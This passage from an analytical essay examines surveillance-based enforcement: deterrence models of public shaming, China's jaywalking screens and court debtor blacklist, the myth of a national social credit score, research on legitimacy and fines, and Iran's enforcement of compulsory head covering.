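| 0.3 | 27% | 73% | 218 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 57% | 339 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 29% | 229 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0% | 0 | 47% |

At first, better detection makes the mark a stronger deterrent. But past a certain point, so many people carry the mark that employers stop avoiding them, and it loses its deterrent effect.

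The employers in this example are what Harel and Klement call unwilling stigmatizers, who don't care whether applicants cross on red and only want to avoid being associated with a marked person. Willing stigmatizers do care, so the last column matters to them. When the cameras catch few people, an unmarked applicant is almost as likely to have crossed on red as a marked one, so willing stigmatizers have little reason to prefer the unmarked one. A clean record is better evidence when the cameras catch nearly everyone. Fluet and Mungan use this to argue that lower detection weakens the incentive to protect one's reputation. Harel and Klement's result therefore holds only if enough people are unwilling stigmatizers, which seems plausible for jaywalking because few people think badly of it.

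How long stigma lasts could matter too. In a model by the economist Lawrence Blume, stigma weakens as more people carry it, and long-lasting stigma leads to more crime, presumably because stigmatized people accumulate.

There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Prescott and Rockoff considered one form of dilution, that large registries had overwhelmed the public, but thought it unlikely because most neighborhoods had only a few listed people. Even the largest registry in their data covered fewer than 40 in 10,000 residents, far below the shares at which the mark weakens in the table.

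A single street screen would not reach those shares either. If it showed 300 different people a day, it would display about 110,000 in a year, or 1 percent of a city of ten million. It would take a hundred such screens to show nearly everyone. The screen would lose force sooner because showing more people leaves less time for each. If it ran for 16 hours a day and showed one face at a time, each of 300 people would appear for about three minutes, but each of 3,000 would appear for under 20 seconds, so fewer acquaintances would see any of them. And where most people cross on red, viewers learn almost nothing about a person from seeing that they did so. Rasmusen (1995), in *Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality*, similarly argues that the information in a conviction depends on how common crime is.

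The fine does not weaken in this way, because its expected cost, pf, keeps rising with p. When a city's cameras catch nearly everyone, the fine may deter most people by itself, and the screen adds the least deterrence.

Searchable records could reverse this, because dilution protects marked people only while avoiding them is inconvenient. Suppose employers can filter out marked applicants with software, so that each further applicant costs 10 yuan instead of 100. At a 0.9 chance of being caught, finding an unmarked applicant would cost 53 yuan, and 89 percent of employers would pay it. The expected cost of the mark would rise from nothing to about 805 yuan.

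## Did China's jaywalking screens and court blacklists work?

The evidence that China's street screens reduced jaywalking consists of a few sentences from police officers and equipment suppliers. There is more evidence on the court blacklist, but it doesn't separate the effect of public exposure from that of being barred from buying plane tickets.

### The numbers from Jinan and Shenzhen

In June 2017 Li Yong, a Jinan traffic officer, said that jaywalking at the junction of Jingshi and Shungeng roads had fallen from 200 cases a day to 20. Shine's *Police go high-tech to shame jaywalkers* also reports that the city's cameras had recorded more than 6,000 cases in the previous month, counting cyclists as well as pedestrians.

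That is about 200 cases a day for all the equipped junctions together, so a single junction can't have stayed at 200 for long. At that rate it would have had 2,800 cases in two weeks, nearly half the city's total. Either the number dropped within days of the cameras starting, or the 200 came from an earlier count, perhaps by officers. In that case the two figures may not be comparable, because officers and cameras count differently. The police did not explain how they got either figure.

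Suppose the count was sound. Several things could have caused the fall even if nobody minded the screen:

- The police now fined offenders, or sent them to a class or to help direct traffic.
- Offenders who chose traffic duty became extra wardens. If one in five of 200 daily offenders chose it, their 20-minute shifts would have added more than 13 hours of warden time a day.
- New equipment attracts attention for a while. Li was speaking no more than seven weeks after the system started.
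- The weeks may have been unusual. AFP's *China shames jaywalkers through facial recognition* (2017) mentions a video, posted that same month, of a woman whom a taxi hit on a crosswalk and a car then ran over. It caused outrage across the country and may have made pedestrians more careful.
- People may have crossed farther along the road or hidden their faces. Lai (2017), in *Chinese Cities Are Shaming Jaywalkers With Facial Recognition Software*, quotes a Weibo user who joked about needing makeup before going out.

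The Chinese researchers Jiang, Zhao and Pei (2011) had already found, in a study of traffic cameras at junctions in China, that comparing violations before and after can exaggerate or understate the cameras' effect because of regression to the mean and general improvements in traffic management.

Shenzhen's figure of 13,939 jaywalkers displayed in ten months, about 46 a day, is even harder to interpret. *Analysis of Traffic Crashes Caused by Motorcyclists Running Red Lights* cites a count in the city of Changsha in which 18.54 percent of pedestrians ran red lights. At that rate, even if only 1,000 pedestrians a day had used the Shenzhen junction, 185 would have crossed on red, four times as many as the screen showed, and a busy junction would have had far more. So either people there were already much more obedient than in Changsha, or the system displayed only a small share of those who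 broke the rule. In the second case, p was low, and neither a fine nor a screen could have deterred many people.

In the same Changsha count, only 0.14 percent of motorists ran red lights. This may be partly because cameras can read their number plates, though drivers also risk losing their licenses.

Other claims come without numbers. Wang Jun of Intellifusion, which supplied the Shenzhen system, said it had reduced repeat offenses. Biometric Update cites a district worker in Beijing who said fewer people jumped red lights after facial recognition arrived there in 2018.

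### Nanjing a year later

The Nanjinger (2018), a local English-language magazine, reported seeing people jaywalk and run red lights every day a year after Nanjing's screens went up in August 2017. It judged that pedestrians and electric bike riders made up the same share of offenders as before. It also reported that many pedestrians waited for the light and that more cars were stopping at crossings without signals.

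This is an impression rather than a count, but it is useful because it dates from after the novelty had worn off, whereas Li's figures came from the first weeks. The magazine also could not confirm that Nanjing's cameras recognized faces or that the people shown were fined. If the cameras did not recognize faces and nobody was fined, Nanjing had public exposure with hardly any detection, and the screens could have failed there while a system with fines worked in Jinan.

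### The trial nobody has run

No published study in Chinese or English appears to have compared crossings that have a screen with similar crossings that do not.

The closest research does not test the screens themselves. *Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety* surveyed people in France about pictures of eyes placed at crossings. It concludes that the pictures could reduce illegal crossing, although most respondents did not report feeling watched or afraid. It also cites a pooled analysis of 15 experiments in which images of eyes cut the risk of antisocial behavior by 35 percent. Printed eyes cannot identify anyone, so this hints that merely feeling watched matters, but people may behave differently at a red light from how they answer a survey. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Geographical and Temporal Risk Evaluation Method for Red-Light Violations by Pedestrians*,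 used surveys and video in Suzhou to find which junctions and times of day had the most violations. Researchers would need that kind of information before starting a trial.

A city could test the screens by sorting its junctions into groups of three with similar violation rates and randomly assigning the junctions in each group to three different treatments. One would get no camera. Another would get a camera, fines sent privately, and a screen showing only how many people the camera caught that week. The last would get a camera, the same fines, and a screen showing offenders' faces. Both screens would let pedestrians know that the cameras work.

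Researchers independent of the police would film each crossing from an angle that hides the screen, so that the people counting don't know which kind of junction they are watching. They would also count people crossing within a hundred meters on either side, and continue for at least a year. The junctions should be far enough apart that few people use more than one.

Suppose 18 percent of pedestrians cross on red without a camera and 12 percent cross where there are private fines, and the city would think a screen worthwhile if it brought this down to 9 percent. Suppose also that the rates at otherwise similar junctions vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 3-point difference, the city needs

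2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 3² ≈ 44

junctions of each kind, or 132 in all. (The 1.96 is for the usual 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 for the 80 percent chance.) Filming more pedestrians at each junction would not help much, since most of the uncertainty comes from differences between junctions. The southern Chinese city that tested machine learning cameras has 2,522 junctions with traffic lights, so finding 132 would not be hard. In this example the drop from 18 to 12 would be the detection effect and the drop from 12 to 9 the publicity effect.

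### A face on a bus and a child in Taiyuan

In November 2018, Ningbo's system mistook Dong Mingzhu's portrait in a bus advertisement for a jaywalker. Shen's *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"* reports that the screen displayed her face with text saying she had just broken the law by crossing on red. Engadget (2018) reports that the screen also displayed her government ID number and gave her surname incorrectly as "Ju". Officers in Jinan checked snapshots before they were displayed, but it is unlikely that an officer did so here, since anyone who looked would have seen an advertisement. The police deleted the record the same day and promised an upgrade. The South China Morning Post reported that Dong's company, Gree, thanked them for their hard work.

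Errors like this do little to weaken deterrence. If someone who waits for the green light still has a chance q of being penalized and displayed by mistake, the deterrent against crossing falls from p(f + s) to (p − q)(f + s). With p at 0.5 and q at one in a thousand, that is a reduction of only 0.2%. The harm falls on the person wrongly displayed. The police learned of the mistake quickly because Dong is famous and the picture spread on Weibo. An ordinary pedestrian matched by the software to the wrong record might never find out.

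In Taiyuan, the capital of Shanxi province, a jaywalking screen drew criticism for working as the police intended. It displayed a child who had jaywalked, with no part of the face blurred, according to a local report. Shen reports in *Facial recognition in China shames jaywalking child, erupting debate* that the traffic police replied that children should be treated like adults, whose pictures stay up for as long as two weeks. One Weibo user compared the display to the posters that denounced "class enemies" during the Cultural Revolution.

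Two weeks is long enough for a child's classmates and neighbors to see the display. Their opinions matter most to the child, and nothing in the system prompts them to forgive. A two-week display is therefore much closer to Braithwaite's stigmatizing shaming than a snapshot that disappears within minutes. Jinan displayed only adults, and the Supreme People's Court barred information about juveniles from its blacklist in 2017, so Taiyuan's police had more careful examples to follow.

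### Are the screens still there?

The latest dated footage of a working screen appears to be a live-streamer's, filmed in Shanghai in June 2023. PetaPixel's *China Uses AI Camera to Capture Jaywalkers and Publicly Shame Them* (2023) reported that the screen showed names as well as faces. Earlier Shanghai screens had revealed less. One described in Pasden's *The Crosswalk Posts Have Eyes* showed only cropped video images of a pedestrian, with the words "suspected of breaking the law" and no identity. Biometric Update reports that Jinan responded to privacy complaints by blurring faces before posting them, which must have removed most of the shame.

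Some screens may still be running in 2026, since old street equipment rarely makes the news, but the police no longer seem to treat them as an important tool. Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site, describes Beijing's campaign against red-light running by electric bikes, which uses officers at busy junctions, publicity and penalties issued remotely from recorded evidence, but doesn't mention screens. The account of a similar campaign in Shanghai's Jiading district describes extra officers, drones and cameras, and doesn't mention screens either.

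Red-light running is still a problem. Electric bikes were involved in 35 percent of Beijing's fatal traffic accidents in 2025, and 24.4 percent of those accidents involved red-light running, or about one fatal accident in twelve overall. In China Daily's *Why all eyes are on delivery riders and red lights* (2026), columnist Kang Bing complains that there are too many riders to catch and that cities can manage campaigns of a few days at most. Jinan's system had covered cyclists from the start. If the police had found that screens cut violations by 90 percent, one would expect the screens to be mentioned now, though cost or privacy concerns could also explain why they aren't.

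### Shame or plane tickets?

Debtors on the Supreme People's Court's blacklist face both public exposure and restrictions, which makes it hard to tell which one gets them to pay. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025*, a guide for lawyers, treats public listing as legally separate from an order restricting high consumption, which bars the debtor from air travel, luxury hotels, buying property and private schools. But listing can disqualify a company from bidding for contracts and lead banks to refuse loans. A court can also forbid a debtor to leave the mainland.

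The court's leaders have described the list as a way to make the people on it comply by exposing them, but in 2018 Zhou Qiang, then the court's president, also spoke of "inconveniencing their daily lives". *“Moral Conviction” plus “Joint Sanctions”* (Ding, 2023) interprets the list as a deliberate combination of exposure and inconvenience, which courts adopted because their ordinary powers had failed to get judgments enforced.

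The best-known success story suggests that the blacklist's restrictions, rather than public shame, led the debtor to pay. Liang Wenjuan, an entertainment manager from Inner Mongolia, borrowed 250,000 yuan in 2011, stopped repaying and ignored the court's ruling. In October 2016 she tried to fly home from Sichuan, but the airline would not sell her a ticket. Cao reports in *Court blacklist derails debt defaulters* that Liang had "almost forgotten about the case" and learned only then that she was on the list. Later that day, one of her employees paid the court 400,000 yuan, the debt with interest. Her name had been public for some time, but the listing could not have shamed her before then because she did not know about it.

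The idea behind the list also came from an inconvenience. In 2010 Yang Haichao, a Beijing judge, was pursuing a man who owed a company 100,000 yuan and had disappeared. Yang froze an account with a few thousand yuan in it, expecting little. The man soon phoned, eager to pay, because his mortgage payments came out of that account and a missed payment would have damaged his credit rating at the bank.

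Courts and newspapers choose such stories because they end well, and the totals suggest that Liang was not typical. By early 2019 the courts had published defaulters' details in 13.22 million cases, according to China Services Info. Over the previous three years, airlines and railways had refused listed debtors 19.41 million flights and 5.61 million train journeys. That is almost two refusals per case, so many debtors must have been turned away more than once without paying, even if some refusals came from one person trying several flights in an evening. Every blocked trip involved someone who had not yet complied, though the total is often presented as a measure of pressure.

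Some debtors evade both kinds of penalty. *Pressure builds for court losers to obey verdicts* (Cao, 2018) reports that a man surnamed Gu, from Jiangsu province, bought plane and high-speed rail tickets illegally while on the list and made 25 trips abroad. He moved money through bank cards belonging to his wife's parents. The article also describes a woman who owed her business partner 25 million yuan and had a face-lift to avoid being found.

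Xi (奚, 2026) reports for the state broadcaster that, by the court's count, 18.85 million debtors had met their obligations under pressure from the list by the end of 2025. This total doesn't measure how many paid because of shame. A July 2025 court statement, reproduced in Backer's (2025) *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering*, attributes an earlier total of 17.1 million to "credit punishment and consumption restriction" together, and includes debtors who only negotiated a settlement. Some debtors would have paid anyway once a court started looking for their assets.

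Public exposure probably accounts for some of the blacklist's effect. The village loan trial found that the threat of having one's name on a blackboard reduced late payment, and a blacklisted company may lose customers who look it up. Still, the evidence that the restrictions work is more direct. Courts could test how much exposure adds by randomly assigning debtors to a spending ban alone or to a ban with public listing. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025) describes a separate restricted-consumption list for people who lack the assets to pay, so courts already impose some bans without public listing. Comparing these people with blacklisted debtors would not isolate the effect of exposure, because the blacklisted debtors have money and the others do not.

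### Why the blacklist shrank

In 2024 the number of people on the blacklist fell for the first time in a decade, and in 2025 it fell by another 5.2 percent. Shao Changmao, deputy head of the court's enforcement department, called this a "positive signal" that enforcement measures and the social credit system were having an effect.

However, the courts had also changed whom they list. Since 2024 they have tried to list only debtors who refuse to pay, not those who cannot. The rules had always required that a debtor be able to pay, but judges often listed people without checking. Courts may now also give a promising debtor one to three months' grace before listing. If 40 of every 100 listed debtors had no assets and the courts stopped listing such people, new listings would fall by 40 percent even if nobody paid more.

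If people were obeying judgments more often, creditors would probably ask courts to enforce fewer of them. The table shows new listings alongside the enforcement cases that courts concluded. The figures come from Backer, Xi, China Justice Observer and the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026. The 2023 listings and 2024 cases are calculated from percentage changes that the Supreme People's Court published.

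| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New listings (millions) | 3.21 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Enforcement cases concluded (millions) | 9.76 | 9.12 | 10.54 |
| New listings per 100 cases | 33 | 27 | 22 |

Cases fell in 2024 but rose by more than 15 percent in 2025, while listings kept falling. At the 2023 rate of listings per case, courts would have added about 3.5 million entries in 2025, but they added 2.3 million. The whole decline since 2023 therefore comes from courts listing fewer debtors per case, as one would expect from the new policy. The work report mentions the 5.2 percent fall in the same sentence as the decision not to list debtors without assets.

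Shao may still be right. Grace periods may lower the rate by persuading debtors to pay before a court lists them, much as Slovenia's threat worked better than its list. According to the work report, the share of civil judgments that debtors carried out without enforcement also rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2025. But other measures could have caused that rise. Tougher criminal rules took effect in December 2024, and courts convicted 4,461 people of refusing to comply in 2025, up from 4,246 in 2023. The courts had also begun moving stubborn cases to different courts, which had settled nearly 300,000 of them by March 2025, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025).

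The removal figures are also hard to interpret. Debtors left the list 2.82 million times in 2024 through what the courts call credit repair, 35 percent more than the year before. The increase could mean that more debtors paid or that removal became easier, and the published totals do not separate the two. In 2025 removals fell to 2.67 million but still outnumbered new listings.

### The national score that doesn't exist

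China has no single national social credit score that bars low-scoring citizens from flying, though many people outside the country believe it does. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who translates Chinese law, was already trying to correct this misconception in China Law and Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018). In the analysis that Backer quotes, Daum explains that the bans on flights, fast trains and private schools come almost entirely from the court blacklist. He thinks the list is better understood as a way of enforcing judgments than as social credit.

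The Chinese government's social credit system is a large collection of records and penalties kept by different authorities. GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) describes a national catalog, published in April 2026, of 13 categories of information that authorities may record, and a list of 14 kinds of penalty. Authorities base each penalty on a particular recorded act, such as defying a court judgment, not on a total score. National rules in force since the same month allow people and companies to have most records removed from public view after they correct what they did.

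Companies do receive ratings. In March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, released an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, the nearest thing to a national score. Some cities have also run points schemes for residents, each with its own rules.

The jaywalking screens helped spread the myth about China's "social credit score". In March 2018 Wang Jun, of the supplier Intellifusion, said that its system would count each pedestrian's violations, and that too many would lower the person's score and make it harder to get a bank loan. He was describing what the product might do, but many readers thought China already worked this way.

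## What happens when people reject the rule, or the way it is enforced?

Most people who cross on red agree that there should be a red light, but they are in a hurry or the road is empty. Most drivers who speed past a school in New York don't want to abolish the limit either. A rule is harder to enforce if many people think it is wrong, or if they think it is reasonable but resent how the authorities enforce it. The formula b > p(f + s) explains little about either case, because it includes what people fear losing but not whether they think they ought to obey.

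### Obeying without being watched

Tom Tyler, a social psychologist at Yale, tried to measure that sense of obligation for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and called 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often each person had broken laws against speeding, illegal parking, littering, disturbing the neighbors with noise, drunk driving and shoplifting. They also asked whether the person expected the police to catch them, whether friends and family would disapprove, whether the act was wrong, and whether people should obey laws they disagree with.

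In Tyler's survey, people's own sense of right and wrong predicted their behavior best. Legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience, also predicted behavior after Tyler controlled for the other answers, and it was a stronger predictor than the perceived risk of punishment. Among residents who had recently dealt with the police or courts, a procedure that seemed fair raised legitimacy more than a favorable result did.

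Tyler argues that a procedure seems fair when people can state their case and the authority applies its rules consistently, explains its decision, treats people with respect and appears to care about them. A camera can do at least as well as an officer by these standards. It applies the same speed threshold to every driver, and New York lets drivers contest the notice, whereas pedestrians in Jinan apparently had no chance to contest their penalties.

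The Chicago findings are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. People who shoplift may talk themselves into thinking less of the law. A strict upbringing might also lead people both to respect the police and to park legally. Respondents reported their own lawbreaking, and some probably gave a respectable answer to every question. Calling people back after a year helped Tyler establish what came first, but it could not rule out a common cause. His later work on the Canberra drink-drivers has the same weakness. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the field in 2017 and concluded that researchers had not yet shown that fair treatment makes people obey the law.

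Experiments have helped only a little. Tyler's review cites a trial by Weisburd and colleagues as evidence that crime can fall while legitimacy rises, but the published results are weaker. The trial covered 120 high-crime places in three US cities. Recorded crime fell by 14 percent where officers trained in fair treatment patrolled, relative to places patrolled by officers without the training. Residents of the places with trained officers were less likely to think that the police harassed people, but their views of police legitimacy did not differ significantly. So if fair treatment reduced crime, it may not have done so in the way Tyler's theory proposes.

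### When a penalty replaces willingness

Penalties might also weaken the reasons people already had for behaving well. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six centers began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, if they collected their children ten or more minutes late. Lateness at those centers roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine.

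As the title "A Fine Is a Price" suggests, parents may have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teachers and begun to see it as a service they could buy. Suppose staying longer at work is worth 15 shekels to a mother, but keeping a teacher waiting makes her feel as bad as losing 20, so she comes on time. If a 10-shekel fine reduces her guilt to the equivalent of 2 shekels, the fine and the guilt together come to only 12, and she stays at work.

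Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a second explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what a center might do if they kept coming late, and they learned from the fine that it would not do much. In that case, parents were responding to a lower expected penalty, as Becker's model predicts, rather than becoming less willing to comply. Both explanations are consistent with lateness staying high.

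The result is famous, but it comes from six centers in one city, and the fine was very small. It does not show that fines generally backfire, and the speeding tickets in Říčany clearly did not. Tyler's review also mentions recent studies suggesting that authorities can use penalties without making people less willing to comply, if they apply them fairly.

The evidence on monitoring without fines is similar. In *Stripped of Agency* (2022), Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed about 100 American employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, work slowly on purpose and steal. Because employers may install monitoring in response to theft, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 other people tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That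 half cheated more. The researchers think that people who feel watched shift responsibility for their conduct to whoever is watching. The effect was weaker among people who felt that their employer treated them fairly.

This finding has held up only in part. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar found at most a slight link between electronic monitoring and misconduct at work. When nearly 400 American restaurants adopted software that flagged theft by waiters, theft fell. These results are compatible if monitoring reduces the violations it can detect but makes people slightly less scrupulous about everything else. If so, a screen at one crossing could reduce jaywalking there while making people less considerate elsewhere, though nobody has tested this.

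### What people think of the screens

In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people about street screens. They showed each respondent a picture and description of three kinds of traffic surveillance. In the first, people watched the camera feeds. In the second, AI recognized violations and identified the people involved. The third added a roadside screen showing violators' faces, names and identity numbers. The analysis covered 601 people, about 200 each from China, Europe and the United States. The table shows average scores from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender.

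| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: ordinary cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| Acceptance: AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Acceptance: AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |
| Perceived capability: AI cameras | 5.03 | 4.18 | 4.08 |
| Perceived capability: AI cameras with public shaming | 4.89 | 3.74 | 3.76 |

Public shaming was the least accepted in all three regions, though in China the gap was small and only the difference from plain AI cameras was statistically significant. Europeans and Americans rated cameras with shaming as less capable of keeping roads safe than cameras without it, while Chinese respondents' ratings did not differ significantly. These ratings conflict with the suppliers' claim, but they are opinions, and respondents could be wrong about what works.

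People in all three regions accepted ordinary cameras about equally, so the higher Chinese scores for the AI systems do not seem to come from a general tendency to give high ratings. Some respondents in China may have been reluctant to criticize a police practice. In the descriptions given to respondents, the people watching ordinary cameras looked for accidents, while the AI also looked for violations, so some respondents may have objected to stricter enforcement rather than to AI. Wang and colleagues recruited people online and through acquaintances, so the averages may not represent each region.

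An average of 3 out of 7 means dislike, but people comply with many things they dislike. To see what happens when many people refuse, we need a rule they reject more strongly.

### Compulsory head covering in Iran

Iran has required women to cover their hair in public since the early 1980s. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died after the morality police detained her for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly. Security forces crushed the protests that followed, killing more than 500 people, and the authorities then enforced the rule less strictly. In April 2024 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, declared that the government had a legal duty to enforce the rule, and ten days later the police launched a nationwide crackdown on violations called the Noor plan.

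The best account of the enforcement system comes from investigators the UN Human Rights Council appointed after the protests. Iran never let them into the country, so they relied on interviews, video, state media and documents such as copies of the warning messages. This is good evidence of which tools exist, but it gives little indication of how often the authorities use each one.

According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), Iran flew drones over public places in Tehran and the south in April 2024 to look for women not wearing headscarves. That month, Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran reportedly installed face recognition at its entrance gate. The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns* says cameras on major roads are also believed to be used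 in this surveillance.

The investigators also obtained a copy of Nazer, a phone app for police and state-vetted members of the public. A user who sees an uncovered woman in a car enters the place, the time and the number plate. The system flags the vehicle to the police and immediately texts the registered owner, warning that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. An update in September 2024 extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

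By 2025 women on foot were receiving texts too. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) describes one woman who was texted that this was her fifth violation and that she had 48 hours to book her own car into a police parking lot for two weeks.

| Where the woman is | Who or what notices her | How the authorities identify her | What follows |
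|---|---|---|---|
| In a car | Nazer users, police, probably road cameras | Number plate | Text to the owner, then seizure of the car |
| On foot | People taking photographs; in Isfahan, also cameras | In Isfahan, phone signals and contactless cards; elsewhere unclear | Text to her or to a male relative |
| At the Amirkabir gate | Camera and guards | Reportedly, face recognition | Guards refuse entry |
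| In a café or shop | Officials and informers | Not necessary | Closure of the business |

The system combines machines, informers and police. Detection depends heavily on people who choose to report strangers. Software then identifies the person reported and sends a warning, apparently without anyone checking whether the report is true. Some women received messages when they had not left the house. People are needed again at the last stage, to tow a car, turn a student away or close a café. In October 2025 an official in Tehran announced plans for 80,000 volunteers to enforce the rule, which suggests that the authorities did not think cameras could do so.

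These messages fail almost every item on Tyler's list. They gave no time, place or evidence, so a woman who wanted to object had nothing specific to dispute. There is usually no street screen, so most women are detected and punished without public exposure. The exception is the texts telling fathers and husbands that a woman "assigned" to them had gone out uncovered. Those texts reached people whose opinion mattered to the woman, though some relatives could be dangerous.

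The penalties could be severe. In July 2024, police shot and paralyzed a woman who had reportedly received one of the texts, according to The Journal. At a UN press conference in Geneva in March 2025, the investigators said thousands of women had lost the use of their cars. A human rights organization counted at least 618 arrests of women under the Noor plan in 2024.

### What women did

Many Iranian women stopped covering their hair despite the headscarf rule. The UN investigators wrote in March 2026 that women and girls across Iran continued to refuse. Kaviani, in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, reported in June 2026 that the patrols had largely vanished from the streets and that uncovered hair was commonplace, although the change was uneven. In AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026), a student from a wealthy part of northern Tehran says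 that she goes without a headscarf but covers most of her arms and legs, and feels overdressed beside her friends. Another woman went uncovered to a government office, where officials normally enforce the rule strictly.

Officials describe the same thing. In Isfahan province, the body responsible for promoting virtue reported more than 97,500 public warnings during the New Year holiday of March 2025. The official who announced the figure called such projects a step towards stronger religious values. But like Shenzhen's tally of displayed jaywalkers, the figure includes only violations that somebody noticed. In September 2026 Kayhan, a hard-line newspaper, called the removal of headscarves a "security threat", which suggests that more than a few women were removing them.

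There seems to be no reliable count of how many women go uncovered. Journalists have mostly spoken to women in Tehran, some of them in its richer districts, and women in small religious towns may behave very differently. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* cites a BBC Persian report that the morality police had reappeared, so the retreat from enforcement may not be steady.

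Surveys show that many Iranians reject the rule. In a 2014 survey that the president's office released in 2018, about half of respondents thought the state should stay out of whether women cover their heads. In 2020 GAMAAN, a research group in the Netherlands, reported that 72 percent opposed compulsory head covering. GAMAAN recruits people online, so its respondents may be less religious than the population. Both surveys predate the protests of 2022. Some women who oppose the law wear a headscarf by choice, so opposing it isn't the same as refusing to wear one.

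### Why the authorities held back

Iran's new "hijab and chastity" law, due to take effect in December 2024, carried fines of up to $12,000 and prison terms of up to ten years. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) puts the typical annual salary at about $8,500. The Supreme National Security Council suspended the law one day after its planned start, officially for further review. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had promised before his election to ease enforcement, never signed it.

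In 2025 the authorities put more pressure on businesses, which are easier to find and have more to lose. They closed at least 365 in 2024 for serving uncovered women or similar offenses, and more than 50 between late June and early September 2025. A café owner may also have no wish to defy the rule. The closures shifted the job of confronting uncovered women from the police to waiters.

Protests over a currency crash then grew into nationwide demonstrations in January 2026, and security forces killed thousands of people. On February 28 the United States and Israel began air strikes, one of which killed Khamenei. AP reports that leaders who want stricter enforcement now say openly that they are waiting. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the father-in-law of the new supreme leader, blamed "wartime conditions". The head of a state cultural body complained, "As soon as we say anything, they say there's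 a war". Closures continued at a lower level. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026) reports that the authorities shut at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran on July 19, and ten cafés in the eastern province of South Khorasan.

Fear of unrest is therefore the best-supported explanation for the restraint, and the war strengthened that fear. But women were already defying the rule in large numbers before the war, despite the texts and seizures of 2024 and 2025.

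Deterrence theory can explain part of this defiance by the low risk of punishment, so the defiance does not prove that surveillance cannot enforce a rule people reject. In a country of about 90 million people, 618 arrests and several thousand seized cars leave most women with a very small chance of a serious penalty, however many warnings are sent. Each woman who defies the rule also lowers the chance for the others. Suppose the police in a city can seize 500 cars a week. If 2,000 women drive uncovered, each has a 25 percent chance of losing her car that week. If 200,000 do, the chance is 0.25 percent. The system can still text a warning to all 200,000, but very few of them will lose their cars.

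Deterrence alone does not explain why so many women started going uncovered at about the same time. Patrols became rarer after 2022, which lowered p, but Amini's death also made going uncovered a way to reject what the state had done, which it had not been for everyone before. That raises b, and every arrest or humiliating text may raise it further. Tyler describes leaders who respond to disappointing results with harsher penalties, lose more trust, and then see no alternative but to make the penalties even harsher. Iran's leaders drafted a law with harsher penalties but decided not to risk putting it into effect.

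Iran's experience therefore shows the limits of a system that needs informers to notice women and officers to punish them, but not what would have happened under a system that needed neither. The suspended law would have moved toward such a system by letting the state freeze the assets of women who did not pay their fines, or refuse to renew their passports and driver's licenses, which computers can do to 200,000 people as easily as to 2,000.

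### How refusal shows itself

Open defiance, as in Tehran, protects people only if many join in, and those who go first take the greatest risk. It is also the only form of rejection that an authority cannot mistake for obedience.

Concealment is safer than open protest, and people can do it alone. The New York drivers who hide their plates, and pedestrians who keep their faces down, may have no objection to the rule, so a covered plate isn't always a protest. Concealment also pushes authorities towards other ways of identifying people. Authorities in Isfahan already use devices that imitate phone masts to pick up the signals of nearby phones.

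People can also attack the equipment. In January 2019 France's interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said vandals had put almost 60 percent of the country's speed cameras out of action during the "yellow vest" protests. The protests began over fuel taxes, but the government had also cut the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 kilometers an hour the previous summer, and many drivers believed the cameras were there to raise money. Drivers caught by the cameras were fined privately, without public shaming, but people who rejected what they saw as the cameras' purpose still attacked them.

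The form of rejection that is hardest to detect is obeying only while someone is watching. Tyler writes that an authority that relies on surveillance can get compliance immediately, but the surveillance "must be maintained indefinitely" because people have acquired no other reason to obey. In the cities that Gallagher and Fisher cite, red-light running soon returned almost to its old level once the cameras were gone. While the cameras were running, nobody could have told from the violation figures which drivers had come to accept the rule and which were obeying only because of the cameras.

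## What changes when enforcement costs almost nothing?

Tyler warned that surveillance must go on indefinitely, which used to mean that most authorities could not afford to rely on it. An officer can watch only one crossing at a time and has to be paid for every hour. Computers are removing much of that expense, which changes both which rules an authority bothers to enforce and how many people it catches.

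### Which rules are worth enforcing?

A person deciding whether to break a rule weighs the gain against the likely penalty, and an enforcer makes a calculation too. Let v be what pursuing one violation is worth to the enforcer, in money, and c the cost of handling the case, from noticing the violation to collecting the fine. The enforcer pursues the violation if

v > c

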